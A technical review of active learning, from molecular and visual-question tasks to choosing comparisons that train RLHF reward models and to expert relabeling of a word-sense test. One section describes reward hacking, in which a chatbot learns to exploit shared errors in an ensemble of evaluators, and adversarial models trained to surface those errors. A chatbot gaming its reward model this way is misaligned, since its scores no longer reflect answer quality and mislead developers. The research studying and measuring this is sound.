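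Other methods compare the items directly. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (Varga-Umbrich, Surana and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of two molecular structures by the features a pretrained network calculates for them. In one of its rules, choosing an item lowers the uncertainty of similar items even before its label arrives, because the formula depends only on the items. Ignoring noise, an item whose similarity to the first choice is 0.9 keeps 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its initial uncertainty, while one with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99%. This rule can favor isolated outliers. Another rule assigns each candidate to the nearest item already chosen or labeled, finds the group with the largest total squared distance from that item, and takes the farthest candidate in the group. It therefore prefers regions that contain many items but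 few labels.

Outliers need a different correction from duplicates. McCallum and Nigam gave priority to documents that resemble many others, and their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labels as earlier versions of query by committee. Choosing items only because they are typical could fill a batch with copies of one common document. Ducoffe and Precioso ranked only a random subset of the pool at each step, which should make it less likely that all the copies are ranked together. Small batches also limit the problem. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan selected five examples at a time from groups of 50 to 1,000, and group size had little effect on the number of labels they needed.

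Redundancy can also occur within a single query. Kim and colleagues train models to imitate slow fluid simulations, in which neighboring time steps are often nearly identical. They run the slow solver only at the steps whose results should reduce the committee's disagreement most, and use the model to fill in the rest. The same budget then covers more starting conditions.

Measures of disagreement are harder to compare when methods also differ in how they fill a batch. On three sets of chemical reactions, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues added 150 structures per round. Selection by network features and groups needed 38% fewer rounds on average than random choice to reach the same energy error. A committee of three needed only 5% fewer, in a comparison with its own target error. But the committee took the structures with the highest scores, whereas the other method spread its choices out, so part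 of the gap may come from redundant batches. Redundancy is unlikely to explain all of it, because committees also did worse in a smaller test with five structures per round. In that test, selecting by disagreement about forces improved the force predictions but made the energy predictions much worse. All three members had started from the same pretrained network, which limited their differences, but committees trained from scratch gave similar results.

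## When random choice does as well or better

A 5% saving is small, and in some tasks choosing which items to label has saved nothing. In visual question answering, a program answers questions about pictures, such as "What is on the shelf?" *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared random choice with seven other ways of choosing which questions to label. Three pick questions the model is unsure about. A fourth, BALD, picks questions on which ten dropout copies of the model disagree. The other three pick questions or pictures unlike those already labeled.

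Karamcheti and colleagues tried five models, from logistic regression to a large pretrained network, on four sets of questions. The smallest had about 4,000 questions on food with 20 possible answers, and the largest had 900,000 with 1,842 possible answers. Each run started with 5% to 50% of the labels, then repeatedly added another 10% and retrained the model.

Hardly any combination beat random choice, and several did worse. The main exception was a fairly simple network, which did slightly better on the two smallest sets when it got labels for the questions it was least confident about. Larger starting sets and more varied batches didn't change the overall result. There was also little to gain from more labels. On a set of 400,000 questions, a model trained on half the labels improved by only 2% when it got the rest.

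### Questions the models could not learn

To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the labels and recorded its confidence in the correct answer on each pass through the data. For 25% to 30% of the questions, its confidence stayed low throughout, even though it had trained on the answers. They inspected a random sample of 100 such questions, and all fell into a few groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture or to know something the picture didn't show. Others had several right answers or needed a long chain of reasoning. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups "collective outliers", because the questions differ from the rest of the data but resemble each other.

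The selection methods chose these hard questions early and turned to easier ones only when the hard ones began to run out. A model that can't read will be unsure about "What is the first word on the black car?" even after a thousand labels for similar questions, even though that question has a definite answer, unlike a coin toss. BALD had the same problem, because its dropout copies also disagreed about many of the hard questions.

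When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool to target the outliers, the selection methods became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still with a tenth. These results support their diagnosis but don't isolate the effect of the outliers. If at most 30% of the pool was unlearnable, at least two-fifths of the removed half must have been other questions. The removal also relied on labels for the whole pool, which a real project wouldn't have.

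These results describe the models of 2021. Current vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, can usually read a word on a car, so that group of outliers should have shrunk. Questions with unclear answers remain a problem. In *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data in which ten people had answered each question and said whether they were confident. They fine-tuned recent models on equally large sets of questions with low, medium and high human uncertainty. The high-uncertainty questions helped least, and adding them to the others made the models worse. But their score gave more credit for answers people were confident about. On the standard accuracy measure the differences were marginal, so such labels may waste money more often than they do harm.

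The proposed remedy is a filter that needs human labels for only a random 5% of the questions. A model learns from these labels how human confidence is usually distributed, and the filter discards unlabeled questions if the model's predictions for them differ too much from that pattern. The model then labels the remaining questions. The whole procedure matched or beat the alternatives with less training data, though this result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

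*Cartography Active Learning* (2021) uses a related safeguard for text, tracking the model's confidence during training and favoring ambiguous items over those the model almost never gets right. *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) reports that every selection algorithm did poorly when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 4,000 labeled items chosen at random, removing the hard-to-learn ones changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of four test sets. This suggests that hard items do little damage in their natural proportion, so a random sample may need less protection from them.

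For items whose labels really are close to coin flips, Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, let the learner decline to answer. Their algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for the probability of a "yes". Suppose the learner may abstain when that probability is between 45% and 55%:

- If the range is 47% to 53%, it abstains and doesn't request a label.
- If the range is 60% to 85%, it answers "yes" without a label.
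- If the range is 40% to 70%, it requests a label.

If the learner can abstain, the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated extra error, even if many items are close to fifty-fifty. Without abstention, those items could use up most of the labeling budget. But each abstention counts as 0.45 of an error in this example, and someone still has to decide those cases. Narrowing the band to between 49% and 51% raises the bound on the number of labels 25-fold. The main guarantee also assumes that one of the learner's candidate functions gives the true probabilities, an assumption that fails for a model that can't read the word on the car.

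### Labels chosen for one model and used by another

Labeled data often outlasts the model that helped choose it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether labels chosen with one model are still useful for training another. Their text classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). The selection methods were uncertainty sampling, BALD, and query by committee with ten members, each trained on a resample of the labels. The table gives the percentage of product reviews that each model classified correctly after training on about 600 labels. Results varied widely across the four data sets, and the product reviews had the largest losses.

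| Model trained | Random choice | SVM committee's choice | CNN committee's choice | LSTM committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 73.6 | 73.8 | 72.6 | 65.7 |
| CNN | 74.1 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 65.2 |
| LSTM | 68.0 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 65.4 |

The committees beat random choice by at most 0.8 points and fell short of it by up to 8.9 points. The LSTM committee chose poorly even for LSTMs. Across all the text classification results, selection beat random choice in 60.9% of cases when the same kind of model chose the examples to label and trained on them, but in only 37.5% when one kind of model chose for another.

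Named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organizations in a text, was an exception. Labeling selected items usually helped, no matter which model had selected them. On one large collection, a simple tagger scored 73.8 when trained on randomly chosen items, 75.5 on items it had selected itself and 75.4 on items a neural network had selected. Items selected by one model can therefore help train another, but a team that expects to replace its model still has a good reason to label some items at random.

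It is also hard to know in advance which method will work. Lowell and colleagues found that at least one selection method beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of model, data set and number of labels, but a project has to pick a method before it sees the results. Comparing that method fairly with random choice means labelling a second, randomly chosen training set, which uses up the savings in labelling. A method that does better early on may also lose its advantage as labels accumulate. Even replacing one standard set of word representations with another noticeably changed Lowell and colleagues' results.

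Published comparisons disagree about whether active learning reliably beats random choice. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) describe one survey in which a common uncertainty method beat random choice on many data sets, and others in which no method did so consistently. They ran more than 4.6 million combinations of data set, model, selection method and other settings, and argue that two surveys with different settings agree only by chance. The reported performance of random choice also differs by as much as 13% between studies with the same data set and settings, according to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026). The review therefore treats repeated random runs as the minimum standard for showing that a gain comes from selection.

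### A weak committee at the start

A committee's disagreement is a poor guide to which items are useful if its members have barely begun to learn. This is known as the cold start problem. With 100 classes and 50 labels, at least half the classes have no labeled example. Items typical of the whole pool are often a better first choice.

*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) measures when the best strategy changes as labels accumulate. On a set of small pictures in 100 classes, choosing typical items worked best up to about 5,000 labels, by about two points. Methods that spread their choices out did best next, and uncertainty methods led only at the end. The statistical analysis placed the two changes at 6,700 and 37,900 labels. By the second change, about three-quarters of the 50,000 training pictures already had labels.

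Pretraining on unlabeled pictures moved the changes to 700 and 11,000 labels. A strong pretrained model is therefore one way to address the cold start. Machnio and colleagues also tried switching methods at the change points, which worked better than keeping one method throughout. But they found these points from complete runs, and a real project would have to detect them during labeling.

Choosing the first examples carefully can give only a brief advantage. In *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026) trained a program to find objects such as ships and vehicles in aerial photographs. They used a pretrained model to pick 50 varied pictures for the first round. The program's detection score was 43.8, compared with 37.2 after a random start, but four rounds later the scores were 56.9 and 56.4.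 Gonsior and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a random starting set did as well as more elaborate ones.

Another approach is to train the model on the task before anyone labels anything. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) first trains a model on artificial pairs of passages that are correct by construction. The model then selects real pairs, and annotators correct its answers instead of starting from scratch. This works only if a program can generate realistic examples with known answers.

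### A training set out of proportion

Selection also changes the mix of items from which the model learns. Machnio and colleagues measure part of this change by the label discrepancy,

LD = ½ Σ_c |p_S(c) − p_X(c)|,

where p_S(c) is the share of class c in the labeled set and p_X(c) its share in the full data. If a class makes up 10% of the full data but 40% of the labels, and there is only one other class, the discrepancy is 0.3. Choosing typical items reduced the discrepancy fastest in their experiments.

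The share of class c in the data, p_X(c), is not known in advance but can be estimated from a random sample. With 300 random labels, the estimate for a class that makes up 10% of the data has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The same sample can serve as a test set in which each kind of item appears about as often as it does in the data. However, it is too small to detect modest gains, since a measured accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Importance weighting can correct the skew that selective querying introduces into training, but not if the learner always queries the top-ranked items, because the others then have no chance of being chosen.

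### Models that need few labels

Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared selection with two other ways of learning from few labels, data augmentation (training on altered or blended copies of labeled pictures) and semi-supervised learning (defined broadly to include several kinds of pretraining). They used three sets of pictures, added 500 labels per round and repeated each experiment 20 times. Selection alone raised accuracy, averaged over the rounds, by 1% to 4% relative to random choice. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning raised it by up to 60% when the pictures to label were chosen at random.

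Selection also took a lot of computation, since budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 labels meant training 20 to 60 classifiers in sequence. But part of pretraining's advantage came from ImageNet, which other people had already paid to label. A specialized field may have no comparable collection.

When Werner and colleagues combined the best augmentation and pretraining for each data set, three selection methods that rely at least partly on the model's uncertainty still consistently beat random choice, with almost no difference between them. Methods that sought only variety didn't consistently beat it. The experiments didn't include a committee, so they don't show how much query by committee would add. The researchers recommend using augmentation and pretraining first and adding selection only if a project needs the last few points of accuracy.

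*Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) also suggests that improving how the pretrained model is adapted should come before improving selection. A better adaptation method raised accuracy by about seven points with the selection method unchanged. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) concludes that selection may also add little when pretrained models are strong and people are comparing chatbot replies.

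### Where selection still wins

Defenders of active learning reply that many of these failures come from poor training or poor settings. *LabelBench* (2023) combined selection with semi-supervised learning on large pretrained image models and found much greater label savings than earlier tests. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion for text. The work combined selection with fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a language model, and with a rule for when to stop training that needs no labeled validation set. These combinations clearly outperformed traditional methods when labels were scarce. The fine-tuning method also favored moderately hard examples, which should help it avoid unlearnable ones.

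Selection has since worked on a task related to the one where it failed in 2021. *Learn 3D VQA Better with Active Selection and Reannotation* (2025) trains models to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes. Models reached fixed accuracy levels with less training when questions were chosen by the model's uncertainty or by information gain than when they were chosen at random. The comparison used each model's best score so far, which a chance high result can inflate, and the accuracy levels were only a few points apart.

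Selection can also help more when the pool contains many irrelevant items. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) adapted a pretrained model to one kind of picture, such as sketches, by choosing training items from a pool that mixed several kinds. BALD with improved uncertainty estimates beat random choice across different budgets and target domains. On two of the target domains, a simpler method was about as accurate once it searched for training items similar to uncertain pictures from the target domain, so much of the benefit may come from finding relevant items. The committee that chose ice structures for a model trained on liquid water had a similar advantage, because ice was unfamiliar to the model and the labels came from a calculation with practically no random noise.

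Selected labels can also do better than random ones on one measure of error and worse on another. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trains networks to fill in missing values in the design of a car-window seal. With about 76,000 selected labels, the model explained 98.4% of the variance, compared with 97.4% for the best random run and 97.6% for a model trained on all 886,215 labels. The selected labels reduced the average squared error by 37% compared with the best random run but raised the average absolute error by 25%. Squared error gives large mistakes extra weight, so the model probably made fewer large mistakes but more small ones. That may be a good trade if one badly wrong value ruins a design, but not if every small deviation costs money.

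## Choosing which comparisons train a reward model

A reward model scores the answers of a chatbot or another AI system. It learns from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train the system to produce answers with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Every comparison takes human effort, so it matters which prompts people see and which two answers they compare.

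The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to people's choices. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use the example of a person who asked for the name of South Africa's president and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. The logarithm is −0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1 and −0.05 if it leads by 3. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the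 probability, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. If developers train only that layer, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the difference between the model's internal features for the two answers in each comparison.

### Early results with ensembles

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and influential paper on RLHF, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward predictors and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin call this method a crude approximation to choosing by information gain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). They add that Christiano and colleagues reported worse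 performance with it in some tasks.

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained each member of an ensemble on a different resample of the comparisons. According to Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), selecting comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than selecting them at random, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members being similar, since they all came from the same pretrained language model.

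Later work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Afrin and Shihab also describe, fits this explanation. When a chatbot was trained against an ensemble of reward models, members that were pretrained separately gave more reliable scores than members that differed only in their fine-tuning. But even the separately pretrained members all shared some errors.

More recent evidence shows a clearer link between disagreement and error. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models on separate sets of prompts, each from a different random start. They tested the committee on 37,614 comparisons from new prompts, treating a language model's choices as the correct answers. The committee's average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest.

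A reviewer who labeled only the most disputed tenth would therefore find about 41 errors per 100 labels, compared with 24 for random choice. That is a useful gain, but this tenth contains only about 17% of all the errors. A randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher variance than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Separate training data may partly explain why the link between variance and error is stronger than in Gleave and Irving's study, but the two studies also differ in their models and labels. Formenti and colleagues measured how well disagreement reveals errors but did not test whether labeling the disputed comparisons produces a better reward model.

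### Buying labels only for disputed prompts

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested whether such labels help in training. Their algorithm, AERO, uses disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label at all. Its committee consists of 20 small output heads on a single pretrained network. Each round uses 128 prompts:

1. The chatbot writes 20 answers to each prompt.
2. Each head votes for the answer to which it gives the highest score, and the vote entropy measures how much the heads disagree about the prompt.
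3. An automatic threshold divides the prompts into disputed and undisputed ones.
4. The oracle compares two answers to each disputed prompt. For each undisputed prompt, the committee's average prediction supplies a synthetic label.
5. Both kinds of label train the chatbot, but only the oracle's labels train the committee, which therefore never learns from its own guesses.

In one run that Singhal and colleagues examined in detail, the median vote entropy was close to 0.42 nats, the value when 17 heads vote for one answer and three for another. The heads voted unanimously on at least a tenth of the prompts in that run.

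The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which engineers developed for separating light from dark areas in images. It sorts the entropies, tries every possible cut and chooses the one that maximizes

w₀ w₁ (u₀ − u₁)²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts below and above the cut and u₀ and u₁ are their average entropies. For five prompts with entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, a cut after the third gives 0.20 and no other cut gives more than 0.11, so the last two prompts go to the oracle. In the experiments, the share of disputed prompts varied from 19% to 66% of a batch.

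For a disputed prompt, AERO takes the answer that one randomly drawn head scores highest and pairs it with the answer for which the heads' estimates of the score difference vary most. For an undisputed prompt, it takes the pair on which the committee's average is most confident.

A filter first removes pairs that appear inherently ambiguous. It drops a pair if the average entropy of the heads' predicted preferences exceeds 0.6 nats. A single head exceeds that threshold when its predicted probability is between 29% and 71%. BALD subtracts this same average from the total uncertainty, so the filter keeps pairs on which the heads are confident but disagree.

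The filter can drop pairs that aren't ambiguous, since a head that has learned little also predicts close to 50%. Singhal and colleagues therefore left it off for the first eight rounds. It dropped many pairs just after they turned it on, but only five to ten prompts per round from about round 30. The pairs dropped early probably looked ambiguous mainly because the heads had seen few labels. Turning the filter off altogether made little difference to the results.

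### What AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with two main alternatives. Both use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Online DPO uses a label for every prompt. SEA uses a committee like AERO's to choose answers, but not to choose which prompts the oracle labels. The table gives the number of oracle labels and the final score on AlpacaEval 2.0. This test measures how often GPT-4 Turbo picks the chatbot's answer over a reference answer, corrected for length.

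| Chatbot | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64,000 labels, 8.8% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 27,300 labels, 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64,000 labels, 12.9% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 31,500 labels, 15.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38,400 labels, 40.5% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 18,300 labels, 44.4% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored as well or better. The AERO and SEA scores for the two smaller chatbots are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, while those for the largest come from one run. Only the gap on Qwen is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On another test, Arena-Hard, the largest chatbot scored 17.0 before any of this training and, after a correction for style, 17.2 with AERO.

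The best evidence that disagreement itself helped comes from a control experiment on the smallest chatbot, in which Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. AERO's average win rate against the original chatbot was higher than the control's at every number of labels, and its advantage over the whole range appeared in all three pairs of runs. AERO did better even though all 20 of its heads share one pretrained network, so the similarity that Gleave and Irving blamed doesn't always make disagreement useless. AERO's training rule penalizes each head for moving away from its own random starting values, which helps keep the heads different.

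The automatic threshold is less important, since a fixed rule that sent the most disputed 46% of prompts to the oracle did nearly as well. In single runs, sending only the most disputed 15% gave a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels, compared with 63.8% to 64.6% for AERO with about 27,000. Otsu's method finds a natural gap in the entropies, but it doesn't factor in whether another label is worth its price. The random control used AERO's larger share of prompts, so these results don't show how much the choice of prompts matters when the oracle labels only 15%.

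The synthetic labels were often wrong. Singhal and colleagues had the oracle check 6,381 of them, and it agreed with only 76.4%, even though these were the committee's most confident pairs on undisputed prompts. Training worked despite these errors, but agreement among the heads would not be enough to verify labels for a project that needed every one to be right.

AERO also takes more computing. Three runs on the smallest chatbot used about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, but needed 110,000 fewer labels. Each extra GPU-hour therefore replaced about 1,200 labels, which is a good trade if people would otherwise have supplied them.

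### Which two answers to compare

Selecting uncertain pairs of answers can work badly even where selecting disputed prompts works well. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained one comparison for every prompt and varied only the rule for choosing which two answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote candidate answers. A committee of small networks estimated each answer's score and how uncertain that score was, the rule chose two answers, and a large language model judged which was better.

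They used each resulting data set to fine-tune a chatbot with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot's gain is averaged over four tests, and the reward model's gain is on RewardBench 2.

| Choice of answers | Gain for chatbot | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
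| Two answers that are each likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small model's answers, with no judging | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.008 for the chatbot or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for the chatbot. This agrees with Gleave and Irving's finding.

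A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with a large expected gap outperformed versions trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the usual uncertainty rules. The reward model benefited less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full data without active selection.

These results seem to contradict the logic of query by committee, because the label for a pair with a large gap is easy to predict. If the committee gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the label provides at most 0.29 bits of information. But DPO also learns from the contrast between the two answers, and the label only indicates which one to imitate. The last row of the table shows how little the label itself can matter. That method produced the best chatbot without using a judge. It treated answers from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than answers from one with 0.6 billion.

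The same shortcut produced the worst reward model, which has to score answers from many sources. The shortcut's advantage for training chatbots also disappeared with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. The two rules that favor pairs with a large quality gap remained among the best with both methods, though random choice also did well when there were many pairs. The results support choosing answers of clearly different quality to train a chatbot, but they don't show that human verdicts on close or disputed pairs are useless.

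### Near-ties and uncertain pairs

"Uncertain" can mean that two answers have nearly equal scores or that their scores are poorly known. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show why a learner should consider both. Suppose it has these estimates for three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated score difference | Plausible range | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
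| A | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 73% to 99% |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 48% to 57% |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 27% to 88% |

Choosing the pair with the widest range selects pair A, although every plausible model scores the first answer higher. Choosing the pair closest to a tie selects pair B, where the plausible models disagree about the winner but all put the odds close to even. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from half the width of the range. This gives −1.0 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.0 for C, so their rule selects C, where plausible models make strong and opposite predictions.

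Measures of committee disagreement differ in the same way. On pair A, all members would vote for the same answer, so vote entropy would be zero, but the variance of their score differences would be the highest of the three. Pair B could split the votes evenly, and AERO's ambiguity filter would drop it. AERO chooses the second answer using the variance of score differences, so it could favor a pair like A even on a prompt that reached the oracle because of a split vote.

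In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are d unrelated comparisons, all with a true score difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference ε. A rule based only on the width of the range keeps selecting all of them for labeling until the hard one is settled. It needs on the order of d/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

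Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. They trained only the final layer of a reward model, in batches of 50 labels, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately when the rule selected its training comparisons than when they were selected at random or by any of four other methods. Near-tie selection did poorly at first but later almost caught up. A method that reduces the model's overall uncertainty did well early but then improved slowly.

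They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models served as judges, and both favored the answers picked with Zhao and Jun's method, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

The theory assumes that the true score is a linear function of the model's features, and the method aims to rank every pair correctly, including close ones. But picking the wrong winner in a close pair does little harm if the two answers are about equally good. Developers who mainly want a better chatbot may therefore prefer pairs with wide gaps, which worked for Melikidze and colleagues. Zhao and Jun's rule is better suited to predicting people's choices between similar answers.

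### When a chatbot exploits its evaluators

A chatbot trained to maximize a reward model's score may learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. Averaging several evaluators' scores helps because their individual errors partly cancel, but the errors they share remain, and the chatbot can still learn to exploit those.

Afrin and Shihab show how this limits selection by disagreement. In a simple case, each of J evaluators makes an error with a shared part c and an independent part u of its own. Then

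variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

The shared part c doesn't appear in the second formula. With four evaluators, if Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.2, the average's error has a variance of 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.15. If Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 2, the error's variance is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1.5. A learner that ranked these two kinds of prompt by disagreement would put the less harmful kind first.

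In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab compared training a chatbot on high-disagreement prompts with training it on randomly chosen ones. Both versions started from the same model, went through three rounds of DPO and used the same number of comparisons. A separate evaluator scored their answers to 120 new prompts. In three pairs of runs, the version trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average advantage was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the results are consistent with a benefit, no effect or a small loss. With only three pairs, the two-sided test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.25, even if every pair favors the same method.

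The pilot also took its labels from the average of the same evaluators whose disagreement had determined the choice of prompts. It therefore tested whether disputed prompts make better training material when no outside information is added to settle the disputes. Labels from an expert might help more.

Formenti and colleagues instead used optimization to search for an evaluator's errors. They trained two language models against their committee of five. The first model writes an answer, and the second sees it and writes an alternative. The second is rewarded for increasing the committee's disagreement about the pair, and the first is rewarded for keeping it low.

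Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of pairs exceeded before training. Afterward, 33.7% did. The share of all pairs that were both above the threshold and misjudged by the committee rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Most of these errors weren't on near-ties. When they counted only pairs for which more than 80% of the oracle's repeated verdicts favored the same answer, the share rose from 2.6% to 7.0%.

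However, pairs are much easier to generate than to label. About 44% of the pairs above the threshold were errors before training, and only 29.7% were errors afterward. The trained models produced more errors in total, but a reviewer would find fewer per label. Formenti and colleagues didn't retrain the committee on these errors, so we don't know whether correcting them would make it harder to exploit.

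### Which oracles were people

None of the 2026 experiments described here collected new comparisons from people. AERO used a reward model with eight billion parameters both to label comparisons and to measure its win rates against the original chatbot. Melikidze and colleagues took their labels from language models, as did Formenti and colleagues, while Afrin and Shihab used the evaluators' average. Zhao and Jun trained on human choices, but took them from an existing collection with one fixed choice per pair.

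A fixed oracle makes close comparisons look more informative than they would be with people. AERO's oracle always gives the same answer to the same pair, however small the score difference. If human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time when the scores differ by 0.1. Finding the majority preference with 95% confidence would take about 1,080 human labels, but only one label from AERO's oracle. The ambiguity filter made little difference with this oracle, but it might be much more useful with human annotators.

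The number of labels may also be a poor measure of human effort. On the smallest chatbot, AERO needed 40% fewer labels than SEA. If people took about two-thirds longer on AERO's disputed comparisons than on SEA's, they would save no time. A test with real annotators would have to time each comparison and collect repeated choices on some pairs, to separate shared preferences from chance.

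## Expert reviewers as fallible and costly judges

Unlike the reward model that labeled AERO's comparisons, human experts contradict one another, especially on the difficult items that models' disagreement tends to select. Philippov and colleagues recorded how often this happened when they built lexEN, their corrected version of the test in which a program picks a word's dictionary sense.

### Three lexicographers and 363 disputed labels

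Philippov and colleagues started from a test of 4,917 items, each with a label that earlier annotators chose. Eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 picked a sense for every item, and the researchers flagged the 363 items whose labels at least six of the eight disputed. A threshold of five would have added 59 items, and flagging every item whose label any variant disputed would have given 867. Unlike in query by committee, an item qualified even if all eight variants chose the same sense, as long as that sense differed from the label.

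The three lexicographers who reviewed these items didn't know which sense was the existing label. Their verdicts, under the two-of-three rule, led to these outcomes:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Reviewers changed the label | 211 |
| Reviewers confirmed the label | 96 |
| All three chose different senses, so the item was removed | 29 |
| At least two could not answer, so the item was removed | 27 |

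The reviewers gave 1,089 verdicts, or about five for each corrected label. Having all three review the whole test would have taken 14,751 verdicts.

The search was efficient, but the reviewers often disagreed. All three gave the same answer on 35.5% of the items, and each pair agreed on 47% to 59%. Their κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone always agrees, was only 0.537. If every item had one right answer and the reviewers erred independently and equally often, each would be right at most 74% of the time, because two reviewers can't both be right more often than they agree, which was 54% of the time on average.

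Some items may not have a single right answer. In a sentence about a court ruling, two reviewers read "evidence" as grounds for a belief and the third read it as the legal term. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, κ rose by 0.20 to 0.740. Merging answers always makes agreement easier, but random groupings of the same sizes raised κ by only 0.09 on average. Three groupings by other researchers gave smaller gains than theirs, with κ between 0.575 and 0.683. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from dictionary distinctions that are too fine for experts to apply consistently, and hiring more lexicographers wouldn't remove that part.

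### How the flagging shapes the corrections

Some words in the test have dozens of senses, so the reviewers' screen highlighted the senses that the earlier annotation or the models had favored. It didn't show where each highlight came from, and the instructions warned that the right sense might not be highlighted. A highlight could still draw a hesitant reviewer toward a model's answer. Philippov and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they suggest having reviewers judge a sample again without highlights.

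Using models to select items also favors those models. Reviewers could change a label only if GPT-5.5 disputed it. The 211 changes turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Most of these changes probably fixed real errors, since at least two lexicographers independently chose each new sense. But if GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake as an old label, the mistake stays in the test and counts as a correct answer.

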